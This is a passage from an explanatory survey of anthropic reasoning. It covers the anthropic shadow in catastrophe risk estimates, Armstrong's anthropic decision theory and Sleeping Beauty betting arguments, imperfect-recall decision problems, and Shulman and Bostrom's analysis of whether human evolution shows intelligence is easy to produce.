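| Chance of surviving the event (Q) | η if the event has an even chance (P = 0.5) | η if the event is rare (P = 0.01) |
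|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 500.5 | 990 |

For rare events η is close to 1/Q, so the bias is greatest for disasters that are both rare and deadly. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. If nobody could survive an event, observers will never find one in their past, whether its probability was 1% or 99%. Ćirković and colleagues infer that we should have no confidence in probability estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

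The factor of 5.5 applies to a thousand planets seen from outside, when P is already known. Someone living on one of them doesn't know P and sees only her own planet's record. To learn anything about P from that one record, she needs a model with more than one possible disaster.

### A series of disasters

The paper's second model divides the past into N slots, each with a probability α of a disaster. Each disaster has a probability β of being lethal. The probability that there are k disasters and that observers survive all of them is:

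P(k disasters and survival | α, β) = C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N slots have a disaster. Summing the full expression over every k gives the probability of survival, which simplifies to (1 − αβ)^N. With four slots and both α and β at one half, observers survive on about 32% of planets. Across many planets, this probability determines how observers are spread over the possible values of α and β, and most live where disasters are rare or mild.

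An observer who knows k but not α or β can work backwards. Ćirković and colleagues assume that every pair of values is equally likely beforehand, which makes the overall probability of surviving exactly k disasters 1 / ((1 + k)(1 + N)). Dividing the first formula by this number gives the observer's credence in each pair. (The published version appears to multiply by it instead, which is presumably a slip and does not change which values come out as most likely.)

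If she finds no disasters, she learns nothing about how lethal they are, so every value of β remains equally likely. Each disaster she finds makes high values of β less likely, because her ancestors would have been less likely to survive it if disasters were very deadly. With two disasters in four slots, the average value of β falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

This model does not reproduce the factor of 5.5. In the formula, α and β appear in separate factors, and the factor for α is the same as for a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads k times in N tosses. The most likely value of α is therefore k/N, the observed frequency, with no correction for survival. The correction disappears because the second model counts our survival as evidence about α, whereas the first assumes it. Which treatment is right became the central question in a later dispute, which also concerns the 2019 estimate of humanity's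 natural extinction rate. In that dispute, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) rejects the correction altogether.

### The crater diagram

Ćirković and colleagues represent the bias as a region on a graph of catastrophe severity against time, which they call the anthropic shadow. A severe enough catastrophe would have killed our ancestors or left the planet unfit for observers for a long time. Life may need tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction, so a very large impact could be compatible with our existence if it happened long ago but not if it happened recently. The shadow's lower boundary therefore slopes down towards the present.

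They illustrate the slope with a half-joking suggestion that some dinosaurs might have become intelligent. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 65 million years ago would have killed any such observers. It would probably also have prevented new observers from evolving two million years later, but it did not prevent humans from evolving much later.

As evidence, "Anthropic Shadow" plots the size of known craters against their age, using the Earth Impact Database. Almost none are both large and recent, and the only clear exception is Chicxulub, the crater from the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The paper adds that we could never find traces of a 100-kilometre asteroid that had struck within the last 545 million years or so, so the absence of such traces does not show that these impacts are practically impossible.

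The diagram is weak evidence for the shadow. Large impacts are rare, so a short recent period would probably contain none even if they were harmless to life. Finding a shadow would require showing that the corner is emptier than the rate of large impacts would predict, which the paper doesn't attempt. It presents the diagram only as a possible illustration and acknowledges that the ages of many craters are poorly known.

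### Which hazards the bias affects

According to the paper, a hazard is subject to the bias if it could have destroyed our species or its predecessors, it is sufficiently uncertain, and scientists estimate its frequency largely from records on Earth. The paper's examples are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and very strong solar flares. The third condition applies to some of these more than others.

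Supervolcanoes are the paper's best example. Volcanologists rely on old craters, ash and ice cores, all of them on Earth. The paper cites suggestions that supervolcanoes caused the extinction 251 million years ago, which killed up to 96% of non-bacterial species, and that the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people.

Astronomers can search directly for asteroids and comets that come near the Earth, and these searches now matter more than crater counts for estimating the risk of impacts. The Moon keeps its craters far longer than the Earth does, but nobody can yet date a large number of them precisely, and most of the big ones come from an exceptional period of bombardment about four billion years ago. The main remaining worry is a possible population of dark comets that telescopes would miss, because researchers do use craters on Earth to argue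 about whether it exists.

Observations of other galaxies show how often supernovae and gamma-ray bursts occur, which reduces the bias. The bias barely affects estimates of the risk of a collision with a passing star or black hole. Five billion years without such a collision would not prove that one is improbable, but astronomers know roughly how many stars are near the Sun and how massive they are, and this knowledge does not depend on the Earth's history.

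Bostrom's two papers differ in emphasis on which hazards are subject to selection effects. In 2005 he and Tegmark wrote that scientists have good direct measurements of impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, free from these effects. The 2010 paper lists the same hazards among those affected, although its discussion then accepts much of the earlier point. Supervolcanoes and unseen comets remain the clearest examples of affected hazards.

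The authors set most human-made risks aside because deep history has no record of nuclear wars or engineered diseases that could be biased. They still consider these risks more probable than natural ones.

They also acknowledge that their model is very limited. It treats P and Q as fixed, although the chance of surviving a given disaster must have changed as our ancestors evolved. It does not combine several kinds of disaster or allow the true rate to change over time. Except where survival is impossible, they say, accurate corrections will need more complex and realistic models. These models would require knowing how past catastrophes affected the evolution of observers, which is controversial even for Chicxulub. If that impact helped our ancestors by removing the dinosaurs, then the assumption that we would certainly be here without it is wrong, and the bias could run the other way.

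### The Large Hadron Collider

The paper ends by criticising the official safety review of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that over 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth since it formed. This is equivalent to running the LHC's entire planned programme about 100,000 times, "and the planet still exists". They ruled out dangerous vacuum bubbles because the universe still exists too.

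Ćirković and colleagues reply that this repeats the error they find in Hut and Rees. No one could have observed the opposite result, so the Earth's survival is no reassurance. Their criticism applies most directly to vacuum decay, where the review relies on the survival of the universe. It is less damaging to the review's case about black holes and strangelets, because Ellis and colleagues also used the survival of other stars, including white dwarfs and neutron stars, which could have been destroyed without killing us. White dwarfs and neutron stars are especially useful because they are dense enough to stop a fast, electrically neutral black hole created by a cosmic ray, which might pass straight through the Earth. The review also gives reasons from physics why any microscopic black hole should evaporate almost at once.

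For vacuum decay, Ćirković and colleagues cite the bound that Tegmark and Bostrom derived from the Earth's late formation. They give the bound as less than one event per billion years in a volume the size of the Milky Way, and present it as a case where accounting for the selection effect made a risk estimate more reliable.

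## Anthropic decision theory, 2011 to 2017

Stuart Armstrong asked how people in anthropic situations should act, whereas the debate over accelerators and catastrophe records was about what to believe. He thought he could answer his question without choosing between SSA and SIA. Armstrong (2011) began a series of forum posts on the idea with *Anthropic decision theory I*, where he thanked Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord, among others, for their help. FHI published his full paper as a technical report in September 2017.

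### Why bets don't reveal credences

Suppose that each time the researchers wake Sleeping Beauty, they offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On waking, a follower of SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2 and a follower of SIA gives it 2/3. The most they would pay for the coupon would normally match these credences, at 50p and 67p. But Beauty wakes twice on tails and buys two coupons, so the price she will accept also depends on whether she counts the profit from both or only from the one she is buying.

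Causal decision theorists choose the act that will bring about the best results, while evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Beauty's choice at one waking has no effect on what she does at the other, so a causal decision theorist ignores the other coupon. An evidential decision theorist counts it, because the two wakings are exactly alike and Beauty will almost certainly make the same choice at both.

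Let x be the price in pounds. A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA expects to gain:

2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 2/3 − x

An evidential decision theorist who accepts SSA expects to gain:

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

Both expressions reach zero at x = 2/3, so both women stop buying at about 67p. The table adds the other two combinations.

| Highest price for the coupon | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
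|---|---|---|
| SSA (tails 1/2) | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| SIA (tails 2/3) | £2/3 | £4/5 |

Armstrong starts from the two entries of £2/3. An evidential follower of SSA generally acts like a causal follower of SIA, so Beauty's behaviour alone doesn't reveal which probability or which decision theory she uses. The price of £4/5 looks like a mistake because it counts the second waking twice, once in the credence and again in the payoff. But the forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining SIA with evidential decision theory against this objection.

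Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. Long runs of trials do not settle Beauty's credence, just as they did not settle credences in the incubator case. The theorems meant to show that rational people must have probabilities restrict how credences change but allow different starting points. He also does not trust our intuitions here, because duplication and induced amnesia played no part in human evolution.

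### Three principles

He therefore uses only what both sides accept: the ordinary odds of the coin, Beauty's goals, and the fact that her copies are identical. ("Copies" here means both the two people in the incubator and one woman's two wakings.) He then adds three principles, starting with the most intuitive.

Anthropic diachronic consistency means that a person can commit her future self to a decision, unless that future self will have different preferences or will forget the commitment. Beauty can commit herself on Sunday to a policy for both Monday and Tuesday, but on Monday she can't commit herself for Tuesday, because she will forget the commitment.

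Under the principle of irrelevant outside details, people should make the same decision in two problems with identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, however each problem came about. Suppose Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday, and someone offers to sell her those memories back just long enough for her to make her decision. Armstrong thinks she should not pay, because the memories would not help her decide. The principle extends his results to the incubator problem, where nobody existed on Sunday to make a commitment.

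Under the third principle, irrelevant inside details, people should also decide alike in two situations that have the same set-up, the same possible combinations of decisions, and the same value for each person in every combination. Identical copies always choose alike, so one buying while the other refuses is not a possible combination.

A causal decision theorist could object that the third principle assumes evidential reasoning. Armstrong replies that the principle is needed only for selfish agents, who would all want everyone to follow it. This is his weakest defence, because a causal decision theorist can want other people to follow a rule and still see no reason to follow it herself, especially if she already exists and never agreed to it.

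### What the coupon is worth

Armstrong's first Beauty cares only about some cause, to which she will give all her winnings. On Sunday she reasons that her future selves will buy one coupon on heads and two on tails. If they pay x each time, the cause can expect:

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

She therefore commits to buying at any price below £2/3. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, does the same, as does someone who adds up only her own copies' wellbeing.

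Now suppose she cares about the average wellbeing of her copies. Each copy gains 1 − x on tails, so the average gain is also 1 − x, and the expected value is:

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

She stops buying at £1/2. Both women give tails a probability of 1/2 in these calculations and differ only in what they value, but the first acts as if she had adopted SIA and the second as if she had adopted SSA.

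If the second woman averages over other people too, her price changes. With Ω other people, the average gain is 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) on tails and the average loss is x/(1 + Ω) on heads. Setting these equal gives a highest price of:

x = 2(1 + Ω) / (4 + 3Ω)

She pays 50p if there is nobody else, about 57p if there is one other person, about 65p if there are ten, and just under 67p if the population is large. SSA behaves in the same way as the reference class grows, so Armstrong compares choosing a reference class to choosing whom to care about. The comparison makes the old difficulty less mysterious, because two reasonable people can care about different groups without either being wrong about the world.

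### Two kinds of selfishness

A selfish Beauty does not care about her other copy, but even a selfish person has to care about some future version of herself, or she would have no reason to plan. Armstrong describes two ways to decide which versions count. He calls the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and they are identical except for their names. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be the one, while if it lands tails, both exist.

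A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty. If the coin lands heads and only Snow White exists, the outcome is worth nothing to her. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White on tails, but on heads she cares about whichever woman exists, because that woman's mind is identical to hers. The table gives the value of each outcome to Sleeping Beauty if everyone pays x for the coupon.

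| Outcome | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| **Expected value** | | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| **Highest price** | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

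The psychologically selfish woman's column is identical to the average utilitarian's. The physically selfish woman's expected value is half the total utilitarian's at every price, so she stops buying at the same price. By the third principle, each selfish woman should act like the corresponding utilitarian.

So selfishness alone does not determine a price. The 2011 post had treated all selfish agents as one type, people who care only about their own welfare. In the 2017 paper, Armstrong accepts that selfishness is not a stable concept, and adds that agents who could change their own definition of it would have a motive to do so. He also suggests deriving a notion of personal identity from people's preferences rather than the other way round. This suggestion is consistent with his approach, but it does not help a person who wants to know which of her possible selves she has reason to care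 about.

### Agents who are not identical

The three principles apply only to identical copies. To extend his results to other agents, Armstrong introduces the linking, a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents could reach. "We will both decide the same way" is one example.

A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Two identical agents who hold the same belief about how their decisions are linked will reason in the same way and decide alike. This makes the belief that they will decide alike true and the belief that they will make opposite decisions false.

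Anthropic decision theory (ADT) is based on this definition. An agent who follows it adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same. Given that linking, she chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, using probabilities that do not take her own existence into account.

In Armstrong's example, each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour so much that it is worth an extra 5p to her, so the two may want different things. They can still adopt the linking that they will decide alike if the price is below about 67p, when both will buy, or above about 72p, when neither will. Between those prices, a belief that they must always decide alike would not be self-confirming, because only a Beauty who liked the colour would buy.

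Several linkings may be possible, and agents may prefer different ones. Even here, a Beauty who likes the colour would choose a different linking from one who doesn't, and it is unclear whether they should choose before or after they find out which they are. Armstrong accepts that ADT is incomplete until someone adds a fair, or at least agreed, method of dividing the gains, and he doesn't claim it is the ideal decision theory. This gap doesn't matter in Sleeping Beauty, because identical agents who follow the same policy can't expect to gain at each other's expense. It matters much more for choices involving distant generations or other civilisations, whose members differ in what they know and want.

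### The presumptuous philosopher and doomsday

Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher uses SIA to favour the larger of two possible universes. In Armstrong's version, the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion copies of him. If each universe contained exactly one philosopher, SIA would give even odds, because its weighting would cancel out, as it does when birth rank is known.

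According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher who follows ADT bets at even odds, because he does not care that his copies in the larger universe would win their bets too. A total utilitarian accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe, because if he is right, a trillion trillion people win. Armstrong thinks this is no stranger than any other case where a tiny probability of an enormous gain outweighs everything else.

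The solution is less complete than it looks. By Armstrong's definitions, only a *psychologically* selfish philosopher bets at even odds. A physically selfish one places no value on a small universe that contains another copy instead of him. If he is equally likely to be any of the possible copies, he accepts the same extreme odds as the total utilitarian. The total utilitarian no longer believes that the larger universe is nearly certain, but he still bets on it and would keep betting on it after strong contrary evidence, as Bostrom's philosopher did.

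Armstrong turns the doomsday argument into a choice between two coupons, one that pays £1 if event X happens and one that pays £1 if event Y happens. Both events have probability p. X would ensure humanity's survival, and the total number of people who ever live would then be Ω. Without X, the total would be a smaller number, ω. Y is unrelated to survival.

For an average utilitarian, a pound is worth 1/N when N people will ever live, because it raises the average by that much. The expected values are:

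coupon on X: p/Ω

coupon on Y: p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

The coupon on Y is always worth more to an average utilitarian, since it may pay out when the population is small. If p is 1/2 and the total populations are 200 trillion and 200 billion, it is worth about 500 times as much. She gives X and Y the same probability, though her preference could lead an observer to think she doubts humanity will survive. A total utilitarian values a pound equally whether the population is large or small, so he has no preference between the coupons.

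The same reasoning reproduces the odds in the original doomsday argument, which uses priors of 5% for a total of 200 billion people and 95% for 200 trillion. To an average utilitarian, a coupon that pays out if the total is the smaller one is worth 0.05/200 billion, and a coupon that pays out if it is the larger one is worth 0.95/200 trillion. The ratio is 1,000 to 19, so she bets as though early extinction were 98% likely, although she believes it is 5% likely.

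This is why Armstrong calls the apparent fear of doom a quirk of the average utilitarian's values, and concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the objective risks warrant. His example shows that someone can bet as if the doomsday argument were sound without believing its conclusion. But ADT takes the 5% as an input, and the example does not refute a defender of the doomsday argument who says we should have revised that figure in light of our birth rank.

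### Whether it answers the original question

People ask anthropic questions even when they have no bet to make. Beauty may wonder how the coin landed, and a cosmologist may want to know which theory is true. Armstrong holds that such questions have no single right answer, because the usual arguments for assigning probabilities fail in anthropic cases.

Those arguments mostly rely on bets and long runs of trials, but other arguments about Beauty do not. Elga reached 1/3 by comparing Beauty's possible predicaments. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, adds a case in which Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she gives heads a credence of 1/2. After the researchers wake her, she updates on having been woken today, and her credence falls below 1/2. Ackermans claims to use only principles that Lewis's followers accept, but needs two further assumptions about Beauty's credences while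 dreaming to reach 1/3. If an argument like this succeeds, ADT leaves out a fact about what Beauty should believe.

ADT also requires non-anthropic probabilities as inputs. These are uncontroversial for a fair coin, but part of the dispute about the risk of a natural catastrophe is over how much evidence the Earth's survival provides. People who adopt ADT may therefore still disagree about which probabilities to use.

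Armstrong claims that ADT, unlike both rivals, can still work when there are infinitely many observers. This holds if the value of an outcome has an upper limit. He thinks a finite number of options is also enough, but that seems doubtful for a total utilitarian, who may face two options that are both infinitely good.

### Betting arguments and updateless decisions

Other philosophers had tried to use bets to work out what Beauty should believe. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but that guarantees her a loss overall. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) repeats Christopher Hitchcock's 2004 example of a Dutch book against Beauty if she gives heads a probability of 1/2 on waking. On Sunday she takes a bet that wins slightly more than $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking she takes another that wins slightly more than $10 on heads and loses $10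 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins about $10. If it lands tails, she wins about $15 and loses $10 twice. Either way she loses about $5.

An evidential decision theorist would refuse the second bet, because accepting it would lose her $20 on tails and gain her only $10 on heads. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares her position to a prisoner's dilemma with a clone, in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

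In 2010 the philosopher Rachael Briggs argued more generally that evidential decision theorists should prefer 1/2 and causal decision theorists 1/3. Briggs favoured 1/3 for a separate reason, which is that the rule behind 1/2 gives very different advice when a person's beliefs include irrelevant details. Armstrong cites Briggs as a precedent for his own results, but thinks that Dutch books rely on a hidden assumption. Beauty loses $5 on tails only if we add the losses from both wakings, and if the two copies don't care about each other, there may be nobody who regards the combined loss as hers.

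In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) gives a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which evidential decision theorists lose money whether they answer 1/2 or 1/3. They lose because a choice can be evidence about what Beauty would do in situations that mirror the present one without being identical to it. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer finds that in a class of "additive" games, those who answer 1/3 do as well as they would by following the best plan made in advance, but he does not extend this result to every game.

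Abramowitz objects that nearly all these arguments, including Armstrong's, measure success by expected winnings. Suppose that Beauty can stake any share of her money on tails at even odds, once on Sunday and again at each waking. To maximise her expected wealth, she should stake everything every time, which leaves her with either eight times her money or nothing. Abramowitz would instead have her maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth. She then bets nothing on Sunday and stakes one third of her money at each waking, which is the share b that maximises (1 − b)(1 + b)². She gets the same answer whether she plans on Sunday with a probability of 1/2 for heads or decides on waking with a probability of 1/3.

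He also proves that someone who answers 1/3 and accepts only bets that make her money grow is safe from Dutch books, while someone who answers 1/2 is not. The result for 1/2 assumes that she judges the bet at each waking on its own. If she takes into account that she will make the bet twice on tails, she applies the same test as someone who answers 1/3 and is safe too. Armstrong's equivalence therefore still holds when bets are judged by growth instead of expected winnings.

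Armstrong calls ADT the anthropic version of updateless decision theory and functional decision theory. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong, recommends the policy that would have looked best before you made any observations. Functional decision theory treats your choice as the output of a procedure that may also run elsewhere, and recommends whichever output would be best. In the thread *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, Armstrong describes ADT as a piece of updateless decision theory that he can justify from fewer and more natural assumptions. A commenter there suggests treating this piece as a one-player game with imperfect information, which game theorists had already studied in detail.

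### Choice under imperfect recall

A player has imperfect recall if she forgets something she once knew. In the extreme case, absentmindedness, a player, like Beauty on Tuesday, cannot tell whether she has been in her present situation before. The standard example is a driver who cannot remember how many identical exits she has passed.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, use a version with three exits. Leaving at the third pays 10, driving past all three pays 1, and leaving earlier pays nothing. Since the exits look alike, the driver can only choose a probability c of continuing at each one. Her expected payoff is:

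c³ + 10c²(1 − c)

She gets 1 if she always continues and nothing if she always leaves. The best policy is to continue with probability 20/27, about 74%, for an expected payoff of about 1.83. This driver needs to randomise, which a player with perfect recall never has to do in a one-player game.

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) make Armstrong's comparison of SSA and SIA more precise. They generalise the answer of 1/3 to a rule that weights each possible history by how often the player faces her present situation in it, and combine this with causal decision theory. They generalise 1/2 to a rule based only on whether she faces it at least once, and combine that with evidential decision theory. Under either combination, a player who follows the best advance policy never wants to deviate from it during the game.

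The converse fails. A driver who always takes the first exit gets nothing, but a causal decision theorist may see no reason to change, because if she continued just this once, she would take the second exit and still get nothing. An evidential decision theorist would realise that changing her choice here means changing it at every exit, and so would find the better policy. In games with several kinds of situation, even evidential players can settle on a poor policy, because improving it may require changing their behaviour in two kinds at once. The two combinations therefore agree about the best policy but disagree about some others, and neither guarantees that a player will find the best.

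Finding the best policy is also computationally hard, and no known method stays fast as problems grow. The 2026 paper therefore uses 61 problems to test ways of finding policies that satisfy the causal condition. Regret matching, which raises the probability of actions that would have done better so far, was often orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods, and it reached payoffs at least as high. Some problems model AI systems that must delete private data, or that cannot distinguish a simulated safety test from real use.

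*Conditional Recall* (2025) studies games in which a player can decide, before acting, to change what she will remember later. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that in games with several players, giving one of them perfect recall can leave all of them far worse off. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) compares single-player decision problems with versions in which the player has perfect recall or perfect information.

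In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) reverse Armstrong's approach of looking for the best policy without using credences. They ask which credences would lead a causal decision theorist to the best policy. They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear one that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take that box alone. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since their choice can't change what is already inside.

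But suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin. On tails it runs a simulation of you and fills the box according to the simulation's choice, and on heads it decides at random whether to fill the box. You now face the decision once on heads and twice on tails, as Beauty does. The reasoning that gives her 1/3 for heads also implies a one in three chance that you are the simulation, whose choice does determine whether the box is full. Even a causal decision theorist should then value taking one box about $333,000 more than taking two.

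Cooper and colleagues extend this to many cases where other agents' behaviour depends on yours, provided their behaviour changes smoothly as your policy changes. They also find cases where that behaviour can change abruptly and no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes causal decision theory consistently compatible with the best policy.

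## What our own evolution shows about how hard intelligence is, 2012 to 2025

Armstrong's method lets people act without choosing between SSA and SIA, but the choice still matters for factual questions, such as how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Some AI researchers care about this question because they treat human evolution as evidence that engineers can build machines as intelligent as people.

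Moravec argued in 1976 that since blind evolution had produced intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had mastered long before people did. Chalmers later gave a similar argument. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this reasoning ignores an observation selection effect, and ask how much of the argument survives once the effect is considered. Carl Shulman was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which was concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

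### Two arguments from evolution

The more general argument is that if a blind process like evolution could find a design for intelligence without extraordinary luck, such designs can't be very hard to find, and engineers will probably find one by some method of their own. The more specific argument is that engineers could copy evolution by breeding programs on fast computers and keeping the most intelligent ones.

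Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing the second approach would take. The world has about 10^19 insects with perhaps 10^5 neurons each, and other animals might bring the total to 10^25 neurons. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, in one year of computing, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the neurons are. (Their inputs seem to give about 10^34 for the lower figure.) The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10^16, and a century of progress at the usual rate would add only about 15 orders of magnitude. Engineers could be more efficient than evolution, which was not directed at intelligence and involved much selection for other traits, such as immune systems. This might reduce the computing required by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that it would be enough.

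Both arguments assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. If it usually fails, copying the process would usually fail too, and evolution's success on Earth would not show that the problem is easy.

### Every observer's ancestors succeeded

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. Under Hard Intelligence, only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces them. In both cases, everyone who looks into their origins will find that intelligence evolved on their planet.

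Suppose the universe is large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere even if it rarely does. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, observers are then certain to find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, whether it evolves easily or with difficulty. This finding therefore favours neither hypothesis.

Under SSA, we can still learn from traits that observers could exist without. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Because bats have it, the second possibility becomes 100 times as probable as the first.

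SIA, by contrast, strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence. That hypothesis implies about 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so SIA multiplies its odds by that factor. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

However, SIA counts only observers with our evidence, which includes having evolved about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence arose very quickly on every suitable planet, few observers would have that evidence, so SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution. It seems to favour a middling difficulty, at which intelligence usually takes several billion years. Shulman and Bostrom accept that SIA rescues the argument from evolution, but only for people willing to settle a question in biology with almost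 no biological evidence.

### What octopuses and crows add

The selection effect guarantees only that every innovation needed for intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors. Traits that also evolved independently in other animals are therefore evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, even under SSA.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Complex learning and tool use therefore do not seem to have been very hard to evolve from the worm-like ancestor.

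In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists possible explanations for this. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such a starting point. The difficult part may instead be getting from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human, which happened only once. Or the ancestor may have had, perhaps by luck, an unusually good type of brain that later evolution could easily extend. Eyes show how such luck could go unnoticed. They evolved separately in many lineages, but all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had.

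Even the fact that human-level intelligence evolved only once is hard to interpret. Humans have driven many species to extinction and now occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will find themselves alone on their planet, however easily intelligence evolves.

This selection effect does not apply to engineers' attempts to build intelligent machines, because we would still be here if they failed. The record of AI systems since 2012 is therefore more direct evidence of how hard the problem is for engineers than anything in the history of animals.

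### Carter's hard steps

Shulman and Bostrom also draw evidence from timing, using an argument Carter published in 1983. Carter compared the average time evolution would need to produce intelligence, if it had no time limit, with the time the Sun allows. The first depends on biology and the second on nuclear physics, so it would be a coincidence if they were about equal. If evolution needed much less time, we should find ourselves on a young Earth, but we don't. Carter concluded that it typically needs much more. Time would then run out on most planets, and on the few where intelligence evolved, observers would probably appear late.

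A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time, α, is much longer than the habitable window, T. The chance that one such step happens by time t is:

1 − e^(−t/α) ≈ t/α

If n hard steps must all happen, the chance of completing them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. With four steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 16 times as likely to produce observers. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* objects that Carter treats the steps as independent, when each can occur only after the one before. Requiring this order divides the chance by a constant (24 for four steps), so the chance still grows in proportion to tⁿ.

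Where all n steps do succeed, their dates are distributed like n points scattered at random over the window. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the average date of step number r as:

r × T / (n + 1)

The steps are on average T/(n + 1) apart, with the same average time left after the last one, regardless of how long each step would be expected to take. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. In those cases, a lock that would normally take 100 hours on average and one that would take a million years both take about a quarter of an hour.

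*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) provides dates for a worked example. The Earth became habitable about 4.2 billion years ago, and the brightening Sun will make it too hot for complex life in about another billion years, so T is 5.2 billion years. Four hard steps divide that time into five intervals, with an average length of 5.2/5, or 1.04 billion years.

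| Transition | Approximate date (billion years ago) | Average date in the model (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Human intelligence | 0 | 0.04 |

The fit is good but doesn't prove much. The last date fits because I chose four steps to match the time remaining, and the model allows each date to vary by roughly a billion years either way. Researchers also choose which transitions to count. Carter's six, which include the first photosynthetic bacteria and the first large animals, fit about as well.

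The estimated number of hard steps depends heavily on how long the Earth will remain habitable. In 1983 Carter thought about half of a ten-billion-year window was left, which implies only one or two steps. By 2007, climate models had lowered the estimate of the remaining time to about one billion years, and he preferred five steps, or six if life began on Mars. He considered anything from about four to eight reasonable.

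Shulman and Bostrom use this to limit how lucky our ancestors could have been. If 1.1 billion of 5.5 billion years remain, the chance that n hard steps would finish as early as ours did is 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this is 21%, and they conclude there were fewer than eight. That is too strict, because the chance does not fall below 5% until there are 14 steps. But for a hundred steps it is about two in ten billion, so luck can't have helped our ancestors at every stage. The model also leaves little room for luck in recent evolution. If the last of seven hard steps has only just happened, there is a less than 1% chance that any of the others happened in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'.

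However, the model limits only the number of hard steps. A single step could be hard enough to make Hard Intelligence true without changing the timing. The model also can't detect luck that took no time, such as the first nervous systems happening to be of a type that could evolve into human brains. If most planets got a worse type that kept better ones from evolving, they would never produce observers, and we couldn't tell this from the dates on planets that did.

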